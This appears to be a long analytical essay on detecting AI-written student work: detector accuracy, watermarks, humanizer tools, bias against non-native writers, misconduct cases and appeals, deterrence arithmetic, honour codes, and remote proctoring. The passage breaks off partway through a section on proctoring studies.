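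The inequality also gives a lower bound on TV, which must be at least *s* − *f*. In the audit by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram caught 97.8 per cent of the Claude Opus 4 passages at a threshold of 0.5 and flagged no human ones. Apart from sampling error, TV for those passages must therefore have been at least 0.978. Ordinary chatbot prose in 2025 was thus far from the point at which the theorem rules out reliable detection. Altered text may be much closer to that point, but a detector's failure to catch it cannot prove this, because a better detector might succeed.

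Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that even a small TV need not prevent detection if there is enough text. Suppose an investigator has *n* independent samples, all from the same source. The distance between a whole set of AI samples and a whole set of human ones is approximately

TV*ₙ* ≈ 1 − e^(−*nI*)

where *I* measures how much the two kinds of writing differ. As *n* grows, this approaches 1, and the limit on AUROC approaches 1 with it. The number of samples required rises with 1/TV², so halving the distance quadruples the amount of text. With a TV of 0.1, an investigator may need hundreds of samples.

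That is realistic for Chakraborty and colleagues' example, a social media account with a long history of posts. A longer essay helps in the same way, because each sentence adds some evidence. But a teacher usually has one essay, and its sentences are not independent. Collecting the student's other work doesn't solve the problem, because the student may have used AI only for this essay.

### Watermarks

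AI companies can make their text easier to recognise by adding a watermark. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that works on tokens, the words and word fragments from which a model builds text. Before the model picks a token, the software uses the previous token to start a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into green and red lists. The software then slightly raises the probability of every green token. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone who knows how the software makes the lists can recreate them and count the green tokens to check for the watermark.

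If a text has *T* tokens, *G* of them green, and the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, then somebody writing without the watermark should produce about γ*T* green tokens. The test measures how far the count is above this, in standard deviations:

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested a watermark on 200-token passages with half the vocabulary marked green, so human text would contain about 100 green tokens. The watermarked passages averaged 159.5, which gives *z* = 59.5 / √50, or about 8.4. The researchers flagged any passage with *z* above 4, which human text exceeds by chance about 3 times in 100,000, and detected 98.4 per cent of the watermarked passages.

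This false positive rate comes from probability theory, so it does not depend on whether the developer collected the right sample of human writing. Frequent repetition of a phrase can distort the count, but the software can avoid this by counting each phrase only once. The test is weakest where there is little choice of wording, as in computer code or a famous quotation, because the software cannot favour green tokens there without introducing mistakes.

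Sadasivan and colleagues point out that all the major providers would have to adopt watermarks, because people could otherwise use a model without one. Rewording also weakens a watermark. A replacement word is green only about as often as a word chosen by a person, so *G* falls towards γ*T* and *z* towards zero. With the false positive rate held at 1 per cent, Sadasivan and colleagues detected 99.3 per cent of watermarked passages before rewording and 9.7 per cent afterwards. They also showed that outsiders can forge a watermark, making human writing appear to come from AI. Google puts a watermark called SynthID into text from its Gemini models, and Pangram's *AI Education* claims that humanizers remove it.

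A watermark is good evidence of AI use unless somebody had a reason to forge it, but its absence is almost no evidence of human writing.

### When AI edits human writing

All the tests so far compare purely human text with purely AI text, but many students write a draft and ask a chatbot to improve it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, studied this with 642 English abstracts from published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–15 and 336 from 2023–25. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to produce three new versions of each abstract: one refined from the abstract alone, one refined with the full article as context, and one written from the article without the abstract. The table shows how much Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

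| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Refined from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Refined with the article | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Newly written from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

Karr and colleagues treat the abstracts refined without the article as a stand-in for light editing that a university might permit. Detectors flagged 38 to 80 per cent of these abstracts, so Karr and colleagues conclude that detectors put honest students at risk.

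Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, with at least some changes, and did not restrict it to grammar. They acknowledge that this is generative rewriting, not verified grammar correction. A detector that flags the result has correctly found AI wording. Whether the flag is a mistake depends on the rule, because a university that forbids AI rewriting would want such text flagged. The labels are also proxies, because they counted every original as human and every Gemini version as AI, however much of the ideas and wording came from the author. Published abstracts are short, formal texts, so the rates may differ for student essays.

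Pangram flagged 26.6 per cent of recent original abstracts in theology but only 2.1 per cent of those in chemistry. Karr and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly, but neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15. If the style of theology caused false positives at anything like the recent rate, some of those older abstracts should have been flagged too. It seems more likely that theologians have started using AI to polish their abstracts, or that their own style has changed.

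The one plainly bad detector in Karr and colleagues' study was a baseline built on GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI. It wrongly flagged 46.7 per cent of the abstracts from 2013–15 as AI-written. A teacher who asks a chatbot whether AI wrote an essay should therefore expect little from the answer.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested five detectors on reviews of scientific papers and also found problems with edited text. Pangram classified 74.7 per cent of AI-polished human reviews as human, and GPTZero classified 10.5 per cent as human. These would be misses under a total ban on AI. Each detector also labelled some of the polished reviews as AI, which would be an error under a rule that allowed polishing. Pangram was more lenient than GPTZero here but stricter in Karr's study, so neither product has a fixed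 tolerance for editing that an institution could write into its rules.

Companies have responded by replacing the human-or-AI verdict with grades. Pangram 3.3, released in May 2026, labels a text human up to a score of 0.25, lightly AI-assisted up to 0.5, moderately assisted up to 0.75 and AI above that. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, the next version labelled only 0.01 per cent of AI-polished student writing as fully AI in Pangram's tests, which used edits by Grammarly, Apple Intelligence and Gemini. If this result holds elsewhere, a rule that allows polishing but forbids AI drafts becomes much easier to check. The detector still cannot show whether the ideas in a polished essay came from the student.

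### Text that a humanizer has altered

Karr and colleagues then ran every version through a commercial humanizer. Afterwards, Pangram and GPTZero each flagged fewer than 4 per cent of the AI versions. Somebody who had an AI write the whole abstract and then disguised it was therefore much less likely to be flagged than somebody who had only asked an AI to improve their prose. The researchers tested only one humanizer, on one setting, and did not check whether the humanized text still made scientific sense.

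Other tests have produced very different results. When Jabarian and Imas used another humanizer in 2025, GPTZero missed about half or more of the altered text in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages. *DAMAGE* (2025), a study by Pangram staff, examined 19 humanizers and found that many existing detectors failed on their output. A detector trained on altered text caught this output while keeping its false positive rate low. In June 2026, Epoch AI disguised AI text in a different way, and the three commercial detectors missed 10 to 18 per cent of it overall and 24 to 29 per cent in scientific writing.

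*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026), the most recent comparison, uses a public leaderboard from October 2026 that ran 33 AI-written texts through 11 humanizers and scored the results with seven commercial detectors. Text from the brand that had defeated the detectors in Karr's study received an average human probability of 0.13. For nine of the other ten tools, the average was 0.60 or more. The texts and settings were different from Karr's, so the comparison does not prove that detectors had learned to recognise that brand. It does show that the figure of 4 per cent is a poor guide to humanizers in general, as a figure of 90 per cent would be if it came from a test on a humanizer whose output the detector could already recognise.

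The detector companies report much better results. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 caught 98.83 per cent of AI text from 13 humanizers in the company's benchmarks and wrongly flagged 0.0041 per cent of human writing. Karr and colleagues tested a version two releases older. GPTZero claims to catch at least 90 per cent of text from every paraphrasing model it tried, and shows an example that Pangram missed. Each company chose its own test texts, so these figures do not show which product is better, but Pangram 4 is the strongest answer so far to Karr's result.

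AI text altered by a humanizer may still score higher than human text, even when it falls below a detector's threshold. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that heavily altered AI text still ranked well above human text, with an AUROC of at least 0.857 for every detector on one dataset, but many scores had moved close to the threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold would catch more of this text but also flag more people who wrote their own. Pangram says it has internal models with near-perfect accuracy on humanized text but does not release them because they produce more false positives.

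Wang and colleagues found the same problem with Jev, a general-purpose model that they asked who had produced a text. On prose from American government agencies, Jev separated human originals from humanized versions with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 for four research detectors. But at a threshold of 0.5, it labelled 24 per cent of the human originals as AI.

Humanizers introduce errors that a careful marker can find without a detector. In the October comparison, each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35 to 65 per cent of the documents that contained one. Markers can check quotations against their sources, though honest students also misquote.

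### Are detectors biased against non-native writers?

In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that detectors were biased against people writing in English as a second language. This was plausible for detectors that look for predictable wording, since people with smaller vocabularies may write more predictably. The test used 91 essays by non-native writers and still shapes the debate, although detectors have changed since.

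Later studies had different results. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than domestic ones, or people who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS language tests more often than those who had not. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the 91 essays from the 2023 study.

Neither result settles the dispute. GPTZero flagged so few pre-ChatGPT applicants that a modest difference between groups would have been hard to see, and applicants to a competitive American master's programme probably write better English than many first-year students. The 91 essays have been public for years, and Masrour and colleagues caution that developers can easily train on public benchmarks. By the 3/*n* rule, even a perfect score on 91 essays is compatible with an error rate as high as about 3 per cent. Pangram lists fewer false positives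 on non-native English among the improvements in version 3.3, so the company evidently thought the previous version needed improvement there. Even so, the large bias reported in 2023 poorly describes the leading detectors in 2026.

Enforcement can be unfair to non-native writers even if a detector's false positive rates are the same for them as for native writers. People writing in a second language have more reason to use AI for translation and polishing. If a detector correctly flags this help and the institution treats it like a complete AI draft, non-native writers will be penalized more often. A rule that separates polishing from drafting might prevent this, but a more accurate detector would not.

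### Human readers

In a test at the University of Reading, teachers caught AI-written work even less often than a weak detector would. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers submitted ChatGPT's answers to unsupervised undergraduate psychology exams without telling the markers. The answers were for 33 invented students, and 94 per cent of them went undetected, according to Scimex's *AI-generated exam submissions evade detection at reputable university*.

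The researchers had not edited the AI answers. Times Higher Education's *AI exam answers undetected and outperform students at UK campus* reports that the answers typically scored half a grade higher than real students' work. In 83.4 per cent of comparisons, they earned higher grades than a random selection of the same number of student submissions. The test measured how often markers notice AI work during ordinary marking, when nobody has asked them to look for it. It did not measure how well they could detect AI work if they tried.

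Some people are very good at recognising AI text. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) studied readers who often use ChatGPT for writing. Pangram's *Case Studies* explains that one reader in the first experiment recognised AI text almost perfectly, and the researchers then recruited four more with similar experience. Tewari writes that such a panel can outperform automated tools, while Pangram maintains that its detector beat the experts. Because the researchers looked for unusually able readers, the admissions officers, with an AUC of 0.70, are probably closer to what an institution can expect from its existing staff.

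After training, markers detected more AI-generated answers but also wrongly flagged more human ones, Mellor reports in *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments, study finds*. In the Open University study, funded by the British awarding body NCFE, 43 markers graded almost a thousand scripts and flagged those they suspected of being AI-generated. The supposed hallmarks of AI writing included superficial answers and a failure to focus on the question, which are also common in weaker students' work.

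## Proof, penalties and deterrence

A detector's flag or a marker's suspicion is often enough to start a misconduct case. Whether a flag should also settle the case depends partly on how many other students disguise their AI use, because a flag is weaker evidence when more of them do.

### What a flag proves

Suppose a department receives 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI, and its detector catches 80 per cent of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human ones. It flags 160 AI essays and 8 human ones, so 95 per cent of the flags are correct. If everyone who uses AI then switches to a humanizer that cuts the detection rate to 4 per cent, about the level in Karr and colleagues' test, the detector flags 8 AI essays and the same 8 human ones, and only half of the flags are correct.

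Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, explains the drop. It is easiest to follow in odds, with *b* for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate:

odds after a flag = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *s*/*f*

Before the check, the odds that AI wrote a given essay are 200 to 800, or 0.25. A flag multiplies these odds by *s*/*f*, which is 80 without the humanizer and 4 with it. The odds after a flag are therefore 20 to 1 without the humanizer and 1 to 1 with it.

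Evasion weakens the case against everyone the detector flags, including a student who pasted in a chatbot's answer without hiding it, because the teacher sees the same flag either way. But the damage is serious only when nearly all AI users disguise their work. If half of them do, the detector flags 84 AI essays and 8 human ones, so 91 per cent of the flags are still correct.

A flag is even weaker evidence when fewer essays are AI-written. Turnitin, whose plagiarism-checking software many universities use, found that at most a tenth of recent Australian submissions were more than 80 per cent AI-written (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*). If 100 of the 1,000 essays were AI-written and the detector caught 4 per cent of them, it would flag 4 AI essays and 9 human ones.

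The best remedy is a lower false positive rate. At 0.1 per cent, the detector in the original example would flag 8 disguised AI essays and, on average, 0.8 human ones, so 91 per cent of its flags would be correct. The leading detectors probably do at least this well on ordinary essays. But by the 3/*n* rule, a university that wants to rely on such a figure for its own students would have to run about 3,000 essays known to be human-written through the detector without a false positive.

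Even a small error rate affects many people across a whole institution. Suppose a university checks 100,000 essays a year, 80,000 of them human-written. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human-written essays, that is 800 false flags a year, however many AI essays it catches. If the errors fall at random, a student who submits 30 honest essays during a degree has a 26 per cent chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99³⁰). If they fall mostly on people who write in a particular way, fewer students receive a false flag, but some receive several.

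### Standards of proof

According to the *Casework note* from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales, universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities. This means a panel must think it more likely than not that the student broke the rule. The burden of proof is on the university. American universities often use the same standard, called "preponderance of the evidence".

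A flag that is right half the time falls just short of this standard, and one that is right 95 per cent of the time easily meets it. Convicting on the better flag alone is still a problem, because the 95 per cent depends on the base rate and the sensitivity, and nobody knows either number for a particular class. A student also cannot do much to answer a score, whereas they can explain a strange reference or produce a draft. The ombudsman therefore tells universities, much as Ofqual tells exam boards, to weigh detector results against other evidence.

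Other evidence can strengthen a case considerably, because each independent piece multiplies the odds again. If one in five AI essays cites a book that does not exist, but only one in a hundred human essays does, finding such a citation multiplies the odds by 20. That turns the even odds in the humanizer example into a 95 per cent probability that AI wrote the essay. A second detector adds much less, since two detectors may make the same mistake on the same essay.

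Courts mostly decide whether the institution acted reasonably and followed its own rules, rather than deciding afresh whether the student cheated. In New York, a court can annul a private university's decision if the university acted without a sound basis in reason or did not substantially follow its procedures. The Minnesota Court of Appeals looks for "substantial evidence" behind a public university's finding. A student can therefore win or lose in court without the judge being convinced either way about whether they cheated.

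### Evidence that has carried cases

Two pupils at Hingham High School in Massachusetts submitted a documentary script about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. Their teacher had allowed AI for brainstorming but not for the script. After Turnitin flagged the script, the teacher checked the document's revision history and found large blocks of pasted text and about 52 minutes of work by one of the pupils. Others in the class had spent seven to nine hours. The footnotes cited books that do not exist, including one attributed to "Doe, Jane".

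That pupil's parents sued, asking a federal court to clear his disciplinary record and raise his history grade from a C-plus to a B. Levenson (2024), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to intervene while the case continued. The judge found that the school had the stronger case on both the facts and the law, and doubted that courts should second-guess teachers over grades and minor discipline. The penalty was a Saturday detention and failing marks on two parts of the project, which the pupil could redo.

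The University of Minnesota won a much more serious case without relying on a detector. It expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, over an August 2024 exam that allowed course materials but banned AI. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the hearing panel cited irrelevant sources, missing citations and inconsistent testimony, and trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI-written work. *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, a guide for universities by the law firm Steptoe, adds that the answers differed in style from Yang's earlier work and contained ideas from outside the course. A federal court dismissed one of Yang's lawsuits in October 2025, and the state appeals court upheld the expulsion in February 2026.

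The Hingham evidence is stronger than the Minnesota evidence because an invented book is hard to explain innocently and anyone can check whether it exists. Graders' confidence is a poor basis for an expulsion, because markers did badly in the Reading test and training led markers in the Open University study to flag more human work. The Minnesota court asked only whether the panel had enough evidence for its conclusion, so it did not have to measure the graders' accuracy.

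Sometimes a student admits to using AI. In a case described by the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, a student told examiners during a viva that AI had helped to write their dissertation. They had not declared this on the submission form, even though they had already been through a misconduct process that explained the rules. The university gave the dissertation zero. The student objected that they had received no credit for honesty, but the ombudsman rejected the complaint. The objection has some force, since a university that relies on admissions but never rewards them gives other students a reason to deny using AI.

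### How appeals have gone

The ombudsman published six cases involving alleged AI use on 15 July 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025). Five concerned students accused of misconduct, and in four of those the university was asked, or agreed, to reconsider the case. In the sixth, an MBA student used a detector to argue that AI had written a marker's feedback, and lost. The ombudsman chose the cases for the lessons they taught and receives few complaints about AI, so they don't show how often appeals succeed.

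The lessons from such cases are mostly about procedure. In one case from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *AI and academic misconduct*, an autistic student supplied notes and plans for an essay and explained that the detection software had wrongly flagged their work before. The university's panel compared the essay with the student's other work, but did not show the student all of that work or properly consider their evidence. After the Office upheld the student's complaint, the university reconsidered and found no misconduct.

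Another university relied entirely on a viva, held so long after submission that the student said they could no longer remember the work well. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator upheld that complaint too, partly because the examiners had not let the student explain how they had written the assignment. In a third case, the panel recorded that an international student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. The Office read the transcript and found that the student had admitted only to looking up synonyms on Google. It still accepted the panel's separate finding that the student had received too much help from another person.

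Even invented references may not settle a case. One postgraduate whose essay contained invented references said they had muddled their notes, and produced the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university found against the student without explaining why it was not persuaded by this account and evidence. It agreed to reconsider after the Office of the Independent Adjudicator raised concerns. The student's explanation may have been false, but the university needed to give its reasons for thinking so.

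An American court took a similar approach in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026). Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, had written a history essay with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100 per cent. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that classified the essay as human-written. The university found a violation and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor who had accused him then encouraged him to contest the finding, writing that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision.

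The judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. The university had ignored the two detector results, had not let Newby bring an adviser, and had allowed the officer who issued the decision to rule on the appeal. The judge also thought the professor's email undermined the accusation. The judge did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate, so the case is weak support for the claim that courts reject detector evidence. Adelphi might have won with the same score if it had given Newby a proper hearing.

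### The cost of accusing people

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). The university called the figures "substantially overstated" but said that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. If the total and the fraction are both right, it dismissed roughly 1,500 cases. The number of false accusations could be lower, because some of those students may have cheated without leaving enough evidence, or higher, because some students found guilty may have been innocent.

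Australian Catholic University's *Turnitin Enhanced Similarity Report* told staff that the AI detector's score could not be the sole evidence for an allegation and that the integrity team would dismiss any case without other evidence. The university says it dismissed such cases, but Bergin reports emails and documents indicating that it regularly relied on the score alone. One paramedic student said the only evidence against them was a report marking 84 per cent of an essay as AI-written. Staff also asked some students for their internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. It stopped using the detector in March 2025.

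Students can lose a lot even when the university clears them. Madeleine, a nursing student, waited six months for a decision while her transcript read "results withheld", and she believes this was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a study of 22 accused students, more than half of whom had extremely severe anxiety. The proportion is uncertain because the group was small and the worst affected students may have been the most willing to take part. Universities can lose money too. EdCentral reports that one had to apologise and pay a student £6,000 for "severe distress" after mishandling an allegation about an online exam, though the case did not involve AI.

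Careful investigation would prevent some of this harm, but it takes time. A tutor told the University of Melbourne Student Union that the university paid for 30 minutes of marking per essay, while a real check for AI took about two hours. In the example of 100,000 essays, a detector with 80 per cent sensitivity would flag 16,800. Checking them at two hours each would occupy about 20 people full time for a year. Computing instructors interviewed for *To Police or to Guide* (2026) also complained about how much work detection takes, and many had chosen to prevent AI use instead, for example with paper exams.

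### When cheating pays

A student who cares only about marks will cheat if the gain is larger than the expected penalty. With *G* for the gain, *c* for the chance of conviction and *P* for the penalty, cheating pays when

*G* > *cP*

How large is *c*? The Guardian's *Revealed* (2025), an investigation based on freedom of information requests, found 5.1 proven cases of AI cheating per 1,000 British students in 2023–24. Newton's list experiment covers the same academic year and suggests that 219 per 1,000 cheated with AI. Dividing one by the other gives

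*c* ≈ 5.1 / 219 ≈ 2.3%

A student who would earn 55 marks alone and 65 with AI gains 10 marks by cheating, but loses 65 if convicted and given a zero. Because conviction is unlikely, the expected penalty is only about 1.5 marks, far less than the gain. Deterring this student at the same chance of conviction would take a penalty worth more than 400 marks, such as expulsion, rather than a zero.

The 2 per cent figure is rough. Newton's confidence interval alone gives a range of about 1.5 to 6 per cent. Newton also left out first-year students and let respondents decide what counted as cheating, so some of the 219 may have done things that no university would punish. The Guardian's count is incomplete because only 131 of the 155 universities it approached supplied any data, and more than 27 per cent of those did not yet record AI cases separately. The University of East Anglia said in *FOI_25-138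 Artificial Intelligence and academic misconduct*, its reply to a similar request, that its records have no such category. The true chance may therefore be higher than 2 per cent for clear-cut cheating.

On the other hand, the estimate covers a whole year. If the typical cheat used AI on two assignments, the chance of conviction for each would be only about 1 per cent. The risk also varies widely. A student who leaves a chatbot's invented references in an essay is much more likely to be convicted than one who rewrites a chatbot's outline. None of these corrections is likely to make conviction probable. The Guardian expected proven cases to rise to about 7.5 per 1,000 in 2024–25, but cheating may have risen too.

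Deterrence, however, depends on how likely students think they are to be caught. Times Higher Education's *Nine in 10 UK undergraduates now using AI in assessments* reports that three-quarters of British undergraduates were confident their institution could spot AI in assessed work. In the 2026 survey reported by LBC, 42 per cent said fear of an accusation put them off using AI. This fear may prevent some cheating, but it probably also discourages uses the rules allow. It may also fade as students see others cheat without consequences. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’* (2025) reports that a sizeable minority already expected to escape detection.

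### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of conviction. In practice, harsher penalties may reduce the chance of conviction, because teachers hesitate to report a student who might be expelled, panels demand more proof, and students contest the case harder. Yang filed several lawsuits, while the student who received zero for a dissertation went only to the ombudsman.

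The best experiment on certainty is Dench and Joyce's *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates*. Telling randomly chosen students in online courses that the university could detect plagiarism had little effect, but telling students that it had caught them and put them on a watch list cut later cheating attempts by at least 65 per cent. Georgia Tech reports that cheating in finance and management courses fell by 80 to 90 per cent in later semesters, though word of mouth may have contributed.

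This suggests that being caught deters people far better than a general warning does. The finding is hard to apply to AI because the researchers' software found students who had copied from one another and missed those who had used outside sources. A university cannot tell AI users that it has caught them unless it has, and if it sent that message on weak evidence, it would accuse honest students.

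Detection and punishment together can work well when the detection is good. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2008 study by Bilic-Zulle and colleagues, in which plagiarism among medical students fell from 21 to 2 per cent after their school introduced plagiarism software and penalties at the same time. The result therefore does not show which mattered more. Plagiarism software also has an advantage over AI detection because it produces the copied source.

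Fear of punishment is also only one reason students stay honest. *Contract cheating is cheap and not easily detectable* (Curtis, 2023) points out that over 20 per cent of the students in Curtis and Clare's analysis admitted to plagiarism, far more than admitted to contract cheating, although plagiarism is much easier to detect. If the risk of detection were decisive, contract cheating should be the more common of the two. Contract cheating usually costs money, which explains some of the gap. *Why students do not engage in contract cheating* (Rundle, Curtis and Clare, 2019) asked 1,204 students for their reasons. Morals and norms came first, then the wish to learn, and only then fear of detection and punishment. People tend to give flattering reasons for their honesty, so the ranking may exaggerate the role of morals. However, a follow-up study found that the academic environment, including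 respect for lecturers and a belief that marking is fair, also ranked above fear.

### Pledges and honour codes

If morals matter, an institution might hope to strengthen them by asking people to sign a pledge. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people filled in forms more honestly when they signed a statement of truthfulness at the beginning instead of at the end, and some government agencies changed their forms as a result. The original authors later joined other researchers in trying to reproduce the effect. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports that they failed in five related experiments with 4,559 participants, and again when they repeated one of the original experiments on a larger scale. Mazar (2023), one of the original authors, notes that the journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021.

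These failures concern where people sign a pledge, not whether signing one helps, and some laboratory experiments have found that pledges reduce cheating. Evidence from real courses is less encouraging. Inside Higher Ed describes a trial by LoSchiavo and Shatz in an online course, where 42 students signed an honour code in the first week and another 42 did not. The two groups admitted to similar amounts of cheating. But 73 per cent of students in an earlier course had admitted to cheating, and at that rate a trial this small could easily have missed a reduction of 15 percentage points.

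The admissions study suggests that an attestation does little to stop someone who wants a place badly enough. It is more useful after a violation, because a person who has signed a clear statement of the rule cannot easily claim not to have known it. In the dissertation case, the unused declaration form helped show that the university had made its requirements clear.

### The case for a rule that is rarely enforced

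A rule may be worth keeping even if an institution can punish only about one offender in fifty, because many people obey such rules anyway. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports a survey of more than 6,000 British students by Gow, Illingworth and colleagues. About a third did not use AI in their studies. Of those who did, 67 per cent said they would not use it on an assessment if told not to. Among habitual users, 5.2 per cent admitted using it most or all of the time when they knew it was forbidden.

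Students answered these questions directly, so the true level of compliance is probably lower. But even if half of the 67 per cent were lying, a third of AI users would still be following a rule that almost nobody enforces. Without the rule, they would have no reason to hold back, and those who wanted to work without AI would have less reason to think that anyone valued it. A rule also lets a school act in blatant cases, such as Hingham's.

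The objection is that an unenforced rule can favour the people who break it. Suppose 100 equally able applicants compete for 20 places, and those who use AI are twice as likely to get one as those who don't. If nobody cheats, everyone has a 20 per cent chance. If 22 people cheat, an honest applicant's chance falls to about 16 per cent. If 56 cheat, it falls to about 13 per cent, while each cheat has a chance of about 26 per cent. As more people cheat, honest applicants lose more places, which tempts more of them to cheat too. AI does not always give such an advantage. In the admissions study, its users were slightly less likely to get in than similar applicants.

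How much undetectable cheating matters depends on why the rule exists. A student who writes a practice essay alone benefits from the practice even if everyone else uses a chatbot, so a teacher can reasonably keep the rule and rely on persuasion. When marks decide who gets a scarce place or a job, honest students lose out to cheats, and an institution that cannot enforce the rule should stop using that piece of work to rank people.

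## Supervised exams, remote and in person

If an institution cannot tell from a finished piece of work who did it, it can watch people do the work. An invigilator can watch in an exam hall or through the student's own computer. Universities hurriedly adopted remote supervision in 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic closed their campuses.

### How remote proctoring works

In remote proctoring, software monitors a student at home through the webcam, the microphone and the computer itself. The exam usually begins with an identity check, in which the student holds an ID card up to the camera, and a room scan, in which they turn the camera to show their surroundings. A locked browser then fills the screen with the exam and stops the student from opening other tabs or programs. While the student works, the software records them and their screen.

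Few institutions can have somebody watch every recording from start to finish, so the software picks out moments that look suspicious. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues describe how the widely used Proctorio does this in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*. It monitors signs such as noise, head and eye movements, copying and pasting, second faces and absences from the room. The teacher sets the weight of each, and the program combines them into a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, a level of up to 35 counts as low and 60 or more as high. The program also counts abnormalities, or ways a student's behaviour differs from the group's. As with a text detector's score, a suspicion level of 60 does not mean a 60 per cent chance of cheating.

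A person then decides what the flags mean. *Examining the Effect of Proctoring on Online Test Scores* (Alessio, Malay and colleagues, 2017) describes one service in which two of the company's proctors reviewed every recording and another that gave the instructor clickable thumbnails. The National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) used live alerts for its 2026 entrance exam. According to Tec de Monterrey, the software could not cancel an exam. It alerted supervisors hired by the company, one for every 150 examinees, and they decided which cases to send to panels of university staff.

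A supervisor watching 150 people in a three-hour exam can give each one an average of 72 seconds. Human review on this scale can dismiss false alarms, but it can do little about cheating that the software missed.

### Does it catch people who cheat?

Bergmans and colleagues tested Proctorio at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. They paid 30 computer science students to sit a test modelled on a first-year exam, and asked six of them to cheat using any technical means they could think of. Five others took the test honestly but acted nervously, to see whether fidgeting and muttering would cause false alarms. The remaining 19 behaved as they would in a real exam. Six staff members then reviewed the recordings without knowing who had been told to do what.

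The software flagged none of the six cheats and none of the 24 honest students. With the default settings, nobody reached a suspicion level of 60, so the lack of false positives doesn't show that the software can tell honest students from cheats. The reviewers caught one cheat, whom the system had locked out several times during the test, and wrongly suspected one honest student.

Another Dutch university recommends that staff always review the 20% of recordings with the highest suspicion levels. At Twente, that group would have included one of the six cheats, no better than a random 20% of students, which would have included 1.2 on average. The researchers, who knew who had cheated and how, then adjusted the settings separately for each cheat to try to move that student into the top 20%. No combination of settings worked for three of the six.

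The reviewers' accounts help to explain this. Laptop cameras showed nothing below the chest, and the room scans were often blurred or left out the desk. Some identity cards were unreadable. Watching a whole recording was so boring that all the reviewers ended up clicking through the moments Proctorio had highlighted. The human check was therefore not independent of the automatic one. Many of the highlighted moments were innocent, such as noise from outside or a student looking down at scrap paper.

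Taken at face value, the reviewers' results give a sensitivity of 1/6 and a false positive rate of 1/24. A reviewer's suspicion would then multiply the odds of cheating by 4, the same as a detector's flag in the earlier example where every AI user had a humanizer.

Six cheats are far too few to measure the software's sensitivity well. Software that caught 40 per cent of cheats would miss all six about one time in twenty (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05). These cheats also had unusual advantages. They studied computer science, knew who the other cheats were and could compare plans, and had no grade at stake to make them nervous. An ordinary student would probably find it harder to cheat undetected. The experiment is good evidence that determined, technically able people could beat this system in 2020, but much weaker evidence about everyone else.

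Most of the participants nevertheless believed that Proctorio would prevent cheating. Bergmans and colleagues compare it to a placebo, which helps because people believe in it. The comparison slightly understates Proctorio's value, since a webcam would easily show two students sitting side by side and sharing answers, which none of the six tried. The comparison does fit subtler cheating, and it suggests that the benefit will shrink as students learn how little the software detects.

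### Does it change scores?

A system that catches almost nobody can still change behaviour, so researchers have also compared the marks of supervised and unsupervised students. Alessio and colleagues studied 147 students on an online medical terminology course at Miami University in Ohio. The course had nine sections, each with its own instructor, and all used the same question bank. Every student was told to work alone and without notes. Four instructors used video proctoring for some or all of their tests.

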